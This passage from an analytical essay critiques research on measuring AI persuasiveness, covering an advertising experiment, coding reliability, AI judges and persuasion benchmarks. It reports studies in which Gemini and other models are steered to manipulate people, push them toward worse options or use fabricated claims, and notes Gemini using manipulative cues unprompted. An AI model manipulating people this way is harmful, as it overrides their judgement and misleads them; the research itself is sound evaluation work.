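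A tie also doesn't show whether scarcity works. In the studies that Barton and colleagues combined, scarcity messages raised people's intentions to buy on average. A simpler explanation for the tie is that this AI advertisement was no better than the one it was compared with.

### The size of the preference and the ranking of the appeals

The published effect sizes are about twice as large as the choices justify. For authority, Meguellati and colleagues compare the 63% who chose the AI advertisement with the 37% who chose the human one, and report a d of 0.52, a medium effect. But everyone who picks the AI advertisement also rejects the human one, so the comparison counts each choice twice. If people liked the two equally, each would get about 50%. The AI advertisement got 13 percentage points more than that, half the 26-point gap between the two advertisements.

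Cohen's h compares two proportions, p₁ and p₂, with the formula h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂). Comparing 63% with an even split gives 1.83 − 1.57, or 0.26, which is much closer to a small effect than to a medium one. For all four appeals together, the researchers report an h of 0.37 and call it medium, but they again compare the two shares with each other. Compared with an even split, h is 0.18. Their significance tests do use an even split, so they don't have this problem.

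Even the corrected figures are not comparable with the average effect of 0.31 that Barton and colleagues found for scarcity, because both advertisements in each Xphone pair made the same appeal.

The ranking of the appeals is also uncertain. The researchers tested each appeal separately against an even split, found that AI led significantly on three of them, and concluded that AI is especially good at authority and social proof. They report no test of whether the four appeals differ from one another, but their counts allow one. If the AI advertisements had the same advantage for every appeal, about 118 of the 200 participants in each group would have chosen them. The actual numbers were 126, 125, 119 and 103.

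A chi-squared test measures how far these counts differ from the expected ones. It gives about 7.0 with 3 degrees of freedom, for a p-value of about 0.07. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 7 times in 100, so the evidence that the appeals differ at all is weak. Authority and cognition differ by only seven people. Scarcity does look lower than the other three combined, with a p-value of about 0.01, but a researcher would choose that comparison only after seeing the results, and comparisons chosen this way produce small p-values too easily.

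### People who recognised the AI advertisement

The 467 participants who correctly guessed which advertisement AI had made were split almost evenly, with 235 having chosen the AI advertisement and 232 the human one. Meguellati and colleagues nevertheless report that the AI advertisements won even among people who knew that AI had made them, and call this "quality resilience". They compare the 50.3% of this group who chose the AI advertisement with the 40.9% of all 800 participants who chose the human one, instead of the 49.7% within the group who did.

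Nearly all of the AI advertisements' lead came from the other 333 participants, who thought that AI had made the human advertisement. They chose the advertisement that AI had actually made by 238 to 95, which accounts for 143 votes of its overall lead of 146.

The share choosing the AI advertisement was therefore 71.5% among people who guessed wrongly and 50.3% among people who guessed correctly. The researchers call this difference of 21.2 percentage points a detection penalty, because they take it to show that an advertisement loses support when people realise AI made it. But participants answered the question about AI after choosing an advertisement, so their choice could have influenced their guess. Someone who has just picked one advertisement and defended the choice in writing may well guess that AI made the other one, as 470 of the 800 participants did. To measure a real penalty, researchers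 would have to tell a randomly chosen half of the participants which advertisement was made by AI before asking them to choose.

The differences between the appeals also give no sign that being recognised as AI hurt the advertisements. Participants recognised the AI advertisement most often in the social-proof pair (75.5%), where it did almost as well as in any other pair. They recognised it least often in the scarcity pair (31.0%), where it did worst and more than two-thirds of participants thought the human advertisement was the AI one. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern, but the wide range in recognition suggests that people's guesses depended heavily on the particular pictures.

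Meguellati and colleagues also conclude that young people are better at spotting AI advertisements. They report a success rate of 72.5% among participants aged 18 to 24 and 49.2% among those aged 65 or over. However, the youngest group had only 32 members, and the correct guesses listed by age add up to 484, while the total given for the whole sample is 467. The conclusion may be right, but the figures need correcting before they can support it.

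### What the design cannot show

The experiment compared AI advertisements with human ones and did not measure the strength of a principle. Every advertisement in the authority group appealed to authority, and measuring what the appeal contributed would have required an otherwise identical advertisement without the expert. The AI version could have won by 63 to 37 whether the experts helped both advertisements, harmed both or made no difference.

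Each appeal also had only one pair of advertisements. Two hundred people are enough to show that one AI advertisement is more popular than one human advertisement, but not that AI is generally better at appealing to authority. A benchmark would need many pairs for each appeal as well as more people.

The result is harder to interpret because the advertisements in each pair differed in both picture and text. Many participants explained their choice by the colours. One who preferred the human advertisement complained that the other picture had "too much brown", and one who preferred an AI advertisement liked its darker colours because they suggested a professor's lecture room. If participants voted mostly because of Midjourney's pictures, the experiment provides little evidence about language models. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the text by showing the same picture with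 both texts, as they did in the personality study.

The results also can't provide a score for a particular model, because the winning advertisements came from a combination of three language models, an image generator and a person who picked the best output. A regulator couldn't use them to tell whether GPT-5 is more persuasive than Sonnet 4. If a second laboratory repeated the procedure with a different person choosing, it could get different advertisements.

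### Whether preference measures persuasion

Participants chose between two advertisements for the same phone. They did not decide whether to buy it, even hypothetically, and people who would never have wanted an Xphone still had to choose an advertisement. Their choices therefore show persuasion only if preference measures persuasion, which is the third premise of the argument for a principle-based test.

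The messages people prefer seem to be the more effective ones only slightly more often than chance. Across 151 pairs of messages, people's judgements of persuasiveness identified the message with the larger measured effect in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than guessing. *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles* reports similar results for advertisements. Copy testing, in which consumers respond to advertisements before a campaign, identified the more effective one in 59% of pairs, and expert judgement did so in 55%. A score for how closely each advertisement followed established persuasion principles did better, at 75%. That study measured effectiveness by how well people remembered the advertisement the next day, which is only a rough substitute for persuasion.

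Supporters of such judgements point out that they correlate with real effects. Across 40 sets of results, the average correlation between how persuasive a person found a message and how much it affected that person was 0.41. But this correlation was measured across people, so it doesn't show how well the judgements compare messages, which is what a benchmark has to do.

An invented example shows how a message can be rated more persuasive but produce less support. Three people read message A, rate its persuasiveness at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100, and afterwards support its proposal at 50, 60 and 70. Three similar people read message B, rate it at 50, 60 and 70, and support the same proposal at 55, 65 and 75. Across all six people, those who give higher ratings also tend to show more support, with a correlation of 0.66. Yet message A has the higher average rating (70 against 60) while message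 B produces more support (65 against 60), so a test based on the ratings would pick the less effective message.

Experiments with AI-written messages raise the same problem. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), paid online workers compared comments by GPT-3.5 with human comments from a debating forum. In 83% of cases, most workers picked the AI comment as more likely to change the view of the person it addressed. Each human comment had already changed that person's view, but nobody had tested the AI comments on the people they addressed. The AI comments may have been more persuasive, but the workers' votes can't show whether they were.

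Levontin, Shuster and colleagues (2025), in *Are Copywriters the Best Humans for the Job?*, measured behaviour as well as opinion. They placed 142 advertisements on ten health topics in an online search campaign and recorded how often people clicked on them. In a separate experiment, consumers judged the professional copywriters' advertisements more persuasive than a language model's, but the copywriters' click rate was no better than the model's. Errors in people's opinions therefore do not always favour AI.

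Ratings of persuasiveness can also change within a conversation without a similar change in the effect on people's opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the chatbot could read each person's heart rate and pupil size. Participants then rated it as less persuasive, but their opinions moved towards its position by about as much as before. The revelation always came at the same point in the session, so tiredness or boredom may have lowered the ratings instead.

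Researchers could get a better measure without selling real phones. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, such as changing how it presents its argument. The relative effectiveness of the versions was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Researchers could therefore show each advertisement to a separate random group, ask everyone how likely they were to buy the phone, and compare the answers with those of a group that saw no advertisement.

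The personality study used part of this design. Participants rated how likely they were to buy the phone after seeing a single slogan, but there was no comparison group that saw no slogan. Among people whose personality matched the slogan, Meguellati and colleagues found no significant difference in intention to buy between the human and AI versions. The larger study used newer models and added pictures, so AI's advantage there may be real, but the researchers did not ask participants about buying.

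### What the experiment establishes about AI advertising

The experiment shows that in 2025 a person without training in advertising could use widely available AI tools to make advertisements that Americans liked at least as much as the human-made ones shown beside them. In three of the four pairs, they liked the AI version more. With 800 participants, the overall preference of 59.1% for the AI versions is very unlikely to be due to chance. AI can produce another advertisement in minutes at almost no cost, so it would be useful to many firms even if it only matched human work.

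The advertising experiment does not show that AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between the two, and results varied widely across studies. AI may do well in advertising, which both *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* and a study covered by MediaPost tested with real audiences.

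Meguellati and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Their participants all came from online platforms in the United States and saw each advertisement once, whereas real advertising involves repeated exposure, competing products and actual purchases. They also tested only one product and a few of the many ways to persuade people.

The researchers nevertheless describe their result as a "conservative lower bound" on what AI can achieve. An amateur selected the advertisements. The researchers did not train the models further on successful advertising, improve their prompts over several rounds or adapt the advertisements to individual viewers. A company could do all three, so the researchers expect AI to perform better when professionals use it.

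This is reasonable for the models, since more effort would probably produce more attractive advertisements. The point about the amateur is less convincing. Choosing the best of several outputs already gives a better advertisement than a model would typically produce, and the author chose for general appeal, which is close to what participants judged. Professionals might not choose much better, because experts picked the more effective advertisement in only 55% of pairs.

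The human advertisements might also have improved with more effort. Nothing indicates that anyone selected them from a larger set, as the author did with the AI ones. If their makers were amateurs too, AI could do worse against an advertising agency than it did in this experiment.

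## Whether counting persuasion tactics predicts changed minds

People's preferences are a poor guide to persuasion, but researchers could instead score what a model writes. They would collect a few hundred of its messages, mark every cue (an identifiable use of a persuasion tactic, whether or not it works) and report how often each principle appears. Such a count measures a model's propensity to use the tactics. It indicates how persuasive the model is only if messages with more cues also change more minds, and the largest experiments so far provide little evidence that they do.

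### How coders label a message

Coders mark each principle as present or absent in a message, using a codebook that defines the principles and gives examples. Shi, Silva and colleagues (2021) describe the process in detail in *Lumen*. They needed about 3,000 labelled texts to train software that would point out influence tactics in phishing emails, propaganda and partisan news. Nine undergraduates attended a workshop on the codebook, then labelled 20 texts and another 40, discussing the results after each round. They then labelled 260 texts jointly so that the researchers could measure how well the students agreed.

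The coders agreed on between 66% and 99% of texts, depending on the category. These percentages can overstate reliability when a cue is rare, because two people who hardly ever mark it will agree on nearly every text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of texts on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders each find scarcity in 5 texts out of 100, but only 2 of those texts are the same. They agree on 94 texts, but would agree on about 90.5 by chance, so kappa is about 0.37.

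In Shi and colleagues' study, agreement between the students who labelled the texts ranged from a kappa of 0.40 to 0.90. That range includes categories outside Cialdini's list, such as blame and emphasis, so it does not show how well the students agreed on any one principle. The students divided the remaining texts among themselves, so most of the labels each rest on one student's judgement.

Differences between codebooks may matter more than differences between coders. Shi and colleagues added calls to action and expressions of indignation to the commitment category, and their coders found commitment in 52% of the texts. An email that says "Click here to confirm your account" contains a call to action, but it does not use commitment in Cialdini's sense because it does not appeal to anything the reader has already said or done. Two laboratories with different codebooks could therefore label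 the same messages carefully and report very different scores for commitment.

The score also depends on what researchers ask a model to write. *Mind What You Ask For* asked twelve models from four families for either rational or emotional arguments on topics such as the death penalty and climate change. Authority appeared in 45.6% of the 517 coded responses, commitment in 41.8% and scarcity in 8.3%. Emotional prompts produced more commitment, social proof and scarcity, while rational prompts mostly produced authority and social proof. GPT-3.5 used only commitment when asked for emotional arguments, but relied mainly on social proof when asked for rational ones. A test with only emotional prompts would have found no appeals to experts or to the majority in GPT-3.5's responses.

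Four researchers coded those responses, and a principle counted as present only if at least three of them marked it. This rule excludes eccentric judgements, but it also excludes subtle cues. If each coder independently had a 60% chance of noticing a quiet appeal to authority, at least three of the four would notice it 48% of the time. Requiring only two would raise that to 82% without any change in the model's writing.

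The topic can also supply a cue. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, a study of religious guidance, used a standard question from a simulated user who had followed one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. A model can refer to that existing commitment, so its answers could score high for commitment even if it seldom uses the principle elsewhere. Rare cues can be missed in a small sample. If a model used scarcity in 8.3% of its answers, a coder who read 28 of them would find none about 9% of the time.

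### One sentence with three labels

The advertising claim "nine in ten cardiologists recommend this blood-pressure monitor" appeals to authority, because cardiologists are experts, and to social proof, because it describes what most people in a group do. If somebody really did survey cardiologists, the claim is also evidence that the monitor is good.

The score for these six words depends on what researchers count. Coders using a codebook based on Cialdini's list would probably record two principles, if they are allowed to mark more than one. Researchers who count factual claims would record one, because a fact-checker could look for the survey. Those who count only manipulative tactics might record none, unless the figure was invented or the writer used it to shame the reader into agreeing.

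Making coders choose a single label for a sentence that fits both authority and social proof would only hide the overlap. Some coders would pick authority and others social proof, so both scores would depend on who did the coding. Allowing several labels is more accurate, but the two counts would then rise and fall together with how often a model writes such sentences, and nobody could tell from the counts which principle affects readers.

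An experiment could separate the effect of the expertise from that of the majority. One group of readers would see the original sentence. A second would see "nine in ten customers recommend it", which removes the expertise, and a third would see "a leading cardiologist recommends it", which removes the majority. A fourth would see no endorsement and instead read how closely the monitor's readings match a hospital's. If the customer version were as persuasive as the original, the expertise would have added nothing, even if coders had confidently labelled it.

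### How well AI judges do the labelling

Labelling by hand is slow, so recent studies have a language model apply the codebook. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to mark Cialdini's six original principles in messages between AI agents. Two people each reviewed its labels for all six principles on 50 messages, and they judged 87.3% of the 600 labels correct. The figure was 91% for social proof, 90% for authority and commitment, and 89% for scarcity. The model was about as accurate when it marked a principle present as when it marked one absent, so its score did not come simply from answering "absent" most of the time.

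The check was fairly lenient, however, because the reviewers saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, though they did not know which model had written the message. When a label is debatable, as in the cardiologist sentence, many people will accept the one they are shown. A stricter test would have people label the messages without seeing the judge's labels, then compare the two sets.

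At 87.3% accuracy per label, the judge also gives many messages at least one wrong label. If errors were independent, it would get all six labels right on only about 44% of messages. These errors matter less for averages over thousands of messages, provided they are not mostly in one direction, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a particular message relied on authority.

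AI judges can do much better on a broader question. In the study of religious guidance, GPT-5.4 rated how strongly each answer encouraged or discouraged a conversion, from 1 to 7. Six people rated 28 of the answers and agreed closely with one another (0.96, where 1 is perfect), and GPT-5.4 agreed well with their consensus (0.90). The researchers had chosen answers from across the scale, which makes high agreement easier to reach. Even so, people may find it easier to tell which way a message is pushing than to name its tactics. GPT-5.4's ratings of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers differed from the human ratings by 0.8 points on average, although the two agreed almost perfectly on other models. An error that affects only one model's style could change that model's place in a ranking.

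The most demanding check, by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, had much worse results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, published in March 2026, describes an AI judge built to find eight manipulative cues in conversations. The researchers first tested the judge on clear examples labeled by university professors who study persuasion and manipulation. It matched the professors' labels 94.8% of the time.

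A harder set contained up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. Two people labelled each response using written definitions, and the judge's accuracy against their labels fell to 57.3%. When the judge marked a cue as present, the human labels matched 69.9% of the time.

The researchers also asked experts to label a few of these hard cases. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the AI judge and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers conclude that the judge has captured a more stable version of the cues than lay people have. The judge came closer to the experts, but 0.15 is still very low. Samples of borderline cases tend to produce low values, so these figures probably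 understate how well the judge does on ordinary conversations.

DeepMind also generated conversations in which a second model played the participant. The judge found cues in 64.5% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, but in only 1.9% when it was told to help the participant decide. The judge therefore doesn't find manipulation everywhere, and it seems able to detect large differences in a model's behaviour, even though it is unreliable on the hard cases.

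### What happened when DeepMind told a model to manipulate

The judge was part of a larger project that measured both propensity and efficacy. DeepMind recruited 10,101 people for nine experiments, one for each combination of country (Britain, the United States or India) and domain (public policy, finance or health). In the British policy experiment, for example, participants considered whether police should use live facial recognition in public places.

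Two-thirds of the participants discussed their topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to pursue its goal using specific manipulative cues, which they call explicit steering. For the other half, they gave the model the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. Instead of talking to a model, the remaining third of participants turned over cards that argued mostly for one side. Since the cards were persuasive too, the comparison shows the effect of the conversation beyond that of one-sided reading.

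Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the rating crossed the midpoint in the intended direction, and as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They then asked participants to act. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give part of their bonus payment to a campaign group, which the researchers later explained was fictitious. The percentages below for beliefs and actions are calculated from the counts in the paper.

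| Public policy experiments | Cards | Gemini, not steered | Gemini, steered to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model responses with at least one cue | – | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Participants whose belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Participants whose belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Participants willing to sign the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Participants who gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

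Steering more than tripled the share of responses with a cue, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the steered and unsteered versions. Both versions did significantly better than the cards on every outcome except donations. Gemini was evidently persuasive, but it had most of its advantage over the cards without the extra cues.

The experiments do not rule out a modest benefit from manipulation. The steered version flipped beliefs about 3.4 percentage points more often (95% interval roughly −2.7 to 9.5). The experiments could easily have missed a gain of 5 points, which would matter to a political campaign.

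The tactics have more support in finance and health. Across all three domains, the researchers compared the two versions of Gemini on twelve outcomes, and the steered version was significantly ahead on three. In finance, it strengthened 49% of beliefs, compared with 42% for the other version. In health, it strengthened 59% versus 50% and flipped 55% versus 41%. It was at least slightly ahead on the other nine outcomes. The same people contributed to several outcomes, so the twelve results are not independent, but their consistent direction suggests that the steering instructions had some effect.

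It is unclear whether the cues caused this, because the AI judge scored only the policy conversations, leaving no cue counts for the two domains in which steering made a significant difference. The instructions also forbade only the unsteered version to deceive, so the steered version may have been more persuasive because it misled people about a supplement, rather than because it frightened them or made them feel guilty. In health, the unsteered version was oddly weak and strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training kept it close to the information in its instructions, which made it dull to talk to. Participants rated it as more repetitive on health than on other topics.

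Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Anyone using a cue count to predict how many people would change their minds would probably need a separate conversion for each country.

### Which cues went with changed minds

DeepMind's eight cues overlap only partly with Cialdini's principles. They are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, doubt about one's surroundings (such as the news media), doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Only the last two resemble social proof and scarcity, and both are narrower. For example, the towel card saying that most guests take part might not count as pressure to conform. The list has no equivalent of authority or commitment.

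The researchers checked whether participants were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained a given cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning an out-group and raising doubts about participants' surroundings were associated with more. If these associations are causal, a total count of cues would be misleading, because it would add tactics that help the persuader to tactics that hinder.

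These correlations warrant caution because the model chose when to use each cue, and it may have turned to fear when a participant was already resisting. Fear would then correlate with failure even if it had helped a little. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32, of which one or two would reach significance by chance. And because the judge mislabels some messages, the true associations could be stronger than the measured ones. Comparing the steered and unsteered versions avoids most of these problems, since the researchers assigned people to them at random.

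The researchers analyzed only cues with more than 150 observations. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most frequent. The written results describe associations for those three and for doubt about one's surroundings, but none for pressure to conform or false urgency, the two cues closest to Cialdini's principles. These results therefore provide no evidence about whether those two cues changed anyone's mind.

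Even the effect of a cue just above the cut-off would have been hard to detect. If the cue appeared in 150 of the roughly 2,400 policy conversations, it would have to raise or lower the petition-signing rate by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be detected reliably. Most research on social proof suggests that a sentence or two would have a far smaller effect.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports associations for Cialdini's principles, although the audience consisted of AI agents. With a single persuader, messages that used liking were 10 to 13 percentage points more common in successful runs for the two GPT models the researchers analysed. When a rival argued the other side, liking was associated with failure instead. Authority was associated with failure for GPT-4o when it had no rival, but not when it had one.

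The topic could explain some of this. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found authority in 81% of messages about technology policy but in only 7% of those about cultural norms, where persuaders relied on liking and commitment. The agents also started with firmer views on some topics than on others. A principle can therefore seem effective or ineffective because models use it on topics where minds are easier or harder to change. To isolate a principle's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign which messages use it.

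*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) came close to doing this with people in a smaller experiment. Its 233 participants each discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help them, another secretly tried to steer them towards a worse option, and the third did the same but also had a set of established psychological tactics to choose from. Both manipulative agents moved people towards worse options more often than the helpful one, but the agent with the tactics was no more effective overall than the one without them.

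That agrees with DeepMind's policy results, but the comparison is much less precise. With 233 people spread over three agents, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The agent without a list of tactics may also have used many of them anyway, since language models are trained on many examples of human persuasion. Both experiments suggest that a list of tactics may add little to a model that already has a goal, but neither shows how persuasive the model would be if it used no tactics.

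### Facts compared with tactics

The largest experiments on AI persuasion compared named strategies directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran with several universities, involving 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The studies covered 707 issues, ranging from health care to immigration.

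The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts, chosen at random:

- Information: present many facts and pieces of evidence.
- Norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones.
- Storytelling: use personal experiences and narratives.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the listener's views before arguing.
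- Debate: combine techniques found in speeches in the British Parliament.
- Mega: read descriptions of all these strategies and use any or none.
- Basic: be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy suggested.

The norms prompt is the closest to one of Cialdini's principles, and the researchers cite his work as a source for it. Its reference to "important" others also draws somewhat on authority, another of his principles.

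The information prompt was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points, so the norms prompt added at most that much. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt, although earlier research on human persuaders supports both. The mega prompt, which let the model choose among all the strategies, also did worse than the information prompt, which told it to concentrate on facts.

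Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what the successful conversations had in common. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, a measure they call information density. Professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The agreement was much better than on DeepMind's hard cases, probably because a factual claim is easier to recognise than an appeal to guilt.

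Prompts that produced more claims were more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight prompts in each study, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of opinion change.

The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions, which differed in the model, its training and the use of personal information as well as in the prompt. The predicted number of claims in each condition accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, or 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training. These figures do not show how much the number of claims explains why one participant changed their mind and another did not.

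Counting claims explains less than those percentages suggest. In one study, researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve replies would be most persuasive, and sent participants that reply. For open models (whose weights anyone can download), this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for some other reason, perhaps because their facts were more relevant or because they used tactics that nobody counted.

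A high count also doesn't mean that people learned something true. When one version of GPT-4o followed the information prompt, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, and the share that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But inaccuracy did not seem to make the conversations more persuasive. Telling a version of Llama, Meta's open model, to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Across conditions, inaccurate claims also had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

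A test that counts uses of Cialdini's principles could miss most of what makes a chatbot persuasive. A model that answers every objection with a relevant statistic might score low on scarcity, commitment and social proof, yet change opinions more than a model that fills its messages with all three.

### The case for the principles

Defenders of a principle-based test can fairly object that Hackenburg and colleagues never tested most of it, because they had no separate prompts for authority, scarcity or commitment. Scarcity would also have been hard to use, since an opinion about immigration is not limited in supply or available only for a short time. Political argument is probably the setting that suits scarcity least, and the results are little evidence of how a chatbot that sells holidays would persuade people.

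The information prompt, the most persuasive strategy, may also owe part of its success to authority, one of Cialdini's principles. Many facts in an argument come with a source, such as a university, a government department or a medical journal. When a chatbot says that "researchers at Oxford found" something, listeners who cannot check the research may respond to the name as much as to the finding. A researcher who counted only claims would attribute the whole effect to information. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the same claims without the sources. If those participants' opinions changed just as much, authority would not be the explanation.

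The basic prompt is also a difficult baseline to beat, because models given a general instruction to persuade already use social proof and authority often. Comparing it with a norms prompt therefore shows only the effect of adding more of what is already there. A model may also follow the prompt badly, just as the agents in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* left out many of the principles they had planned to use. A prompt could therefore produce a disappointing result because the principle is weak or because the model hardly used it.

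These objections make it reasonable to keep studying the principles, but they do not make counting tactics a good measure of persuasiveness. If authority works mainly through well-chosen sources, two models with the same number of appeals to authority may differ greatly in how persuasive they are. The count omits the quality of an appeal, its fit with the listener and the facts that accompany it.

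A model's propensity to manipulate can still matter for its own sake. DeepMind's researchers argue that trying to get around someone's judgement wrongs that person even if the attempt fails, much as attempted fraud is wrong even when nobody loses money. On that view, a developer should care that Gemini used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its policy responses without being told to, whatever the effect on participants. Gemini had a hidden goal in that test, so the figure does not describe everyday use. But if the rate rose to 20% in the next model, with the same instructions and the same judge, that would be a good reason to find out what had changed.

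Researchers could test whether the principles add persuasive power by adapting the design that Hackenburg and colleagues used. They would write one prompt for each principle and one that tells the model to avoid all of them, and ask for the same factual claims in every version. They would then count the cues to confirm that the prompts had worked, and compare each group's opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The experiment would need many participants. If Hackenburg and colleagues' 91,000 conversations were spread evenly over their eight prompts, each prompt had about 11,000, and the estimated advantage of the information prompt still had a margin of error of almost half a point either way.

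## What a reproducible score would require

Even with a good codebook, two laboratories could test the same model and get different scores, because they might use different versions of the model, word the request differently, keep different messages or show them to different readers. The second premise, that researchers can score a model's use of the principles reproducibly, holds only if they can control these differences or average them out.

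### What can change the score

A reproducible score would have to specify the exact version of the model, because a name such as GPT-4o covers several versions that OpenAI released months apart. It would also have to specify the technical settings, since even those that look trivial can matter. In one of their nine tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues limited each debate message to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. When they removed the limit, the new ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.21 with the old one.

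The wording of the request matters too. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked Llama 3 to paraphrase short texts, in a request that didn't mention persuasion. Its versions tended to sound less persuasive than the originals when they told it that it was a helpful assistant, and more persuasive when they told it that it was a tabloid journalist.

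Model output is also partly random, so the same prompt produces different messages. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a fifth of each test twice. For the eight reliable tests, the correlation between the rankings from the two runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.99. The lowest came from a test with only 80 conversations per model, which suggests that averaging over more messages would make the rankings more reproducible.

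Picking the best message has the opposite effect. If the quality of a model's advertisements follows a bell curve, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the better of two about 0.6. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores because one generated more advertisements before choosing, as one author did in the advertising experiment.

Readers also differ. Pauli and colleagues recruited people with degrees in the arts or humanities and redid 15.9% of the annotations because the raters had failed checks or agreed too little with one another. This probably produced cleaner data, but ordinary readers might agree less. Google DeepMind's results differed between countries, and responses may change as people get used to AI writing.

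A laboratory can publish its model version, prompts, settings and rule for selecting messages so that others can copy them. It also needs a rule for refusals, which five of the seven academic studies behind the nine tests do not mention. A score for one topic in one country in one month might be reproducible but of little use, so researchers have to sample topics, readers and dates widely and report how much the results vary.

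### What the existing tests measure

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduces PersuasionBench, a set of tasks, and PersuasionArena, a competition between models. The data are 1.57 million pairs of company tweets. In most pairs, the same account posted both tweets within 45 days and their content was similar, but one got far more likes. In one task, models pick the more popular tweet. GPT-4o was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 60% to 62% of the time after seeing ten examples.

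In another task, models rewrite the less popular of two tweets. Nobody posts the new version, so a separate model trained on the whole dataset judges whether it would do better. This judge picked the more popular of two real tweets about 81% of the time, but those tweets were in its training data, so its accuracy on new ones could be lower. The likes came from real people, but a like does not show that anyone changed their mind or bought anything.

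Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive a text sounds. They collected 2,697 pairs of a short text and its AI rewrite. For each pair, three people chose the text with more persuasive language and said how much more it had. Agreement was fairly good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61. The researchers then trained a model to predict these judgements, and its scores correlated with the human ones at 0.85. They state that the test does not measure whether persuasion succeeds.

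*Persuade Me if You Can* replaces the reader with a second model. Bozdag and colleagues had one model argue for a claim and the other rate its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5 before and after. The score is the change in agreement divided by the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 4 to 5 therefore scores 1, while a rise from 2 to 4 scores only 0.67, even though it is a larger change.

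Some persuadees also gave unstable opinions. When the researchers asked the small model Llama-3.1-8B for its opinion of each claim five times, the most common answer matched its original rating for only 16% of claims, compared with 75% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. In the version that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the ranking of persuaders correlated at 0.90 with the models' scores for general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so a high persuasion score may mostly reflect general ability.

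*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses Cialdini's six original principles, but it tests whether models recognise them. It gave models multiple-choice questions about 525 conversations, such as whether a speaker meant to make a garden tour seem rare or to show expertise. People identified the persuader's intention 78% of the time and the best of the eight models did so 46% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better, but a model that recognises scarcity well is not necessarily good at using it to sell a holiday.

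*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* comes closer to scoring the principles separately. Its eleven strategies include authority, scarcity and conformity, which is close to social proof. Each of four models used them to argue for false claims, such as that a Munich writer had worked in Paris. Scarcity raised one Llama model's success rate from 29% to 42% but changed the other models' rates by less than five percentage points. Authority raised the Llama model's rate slightly but reduced the Falcon model's from 68% to 61%.

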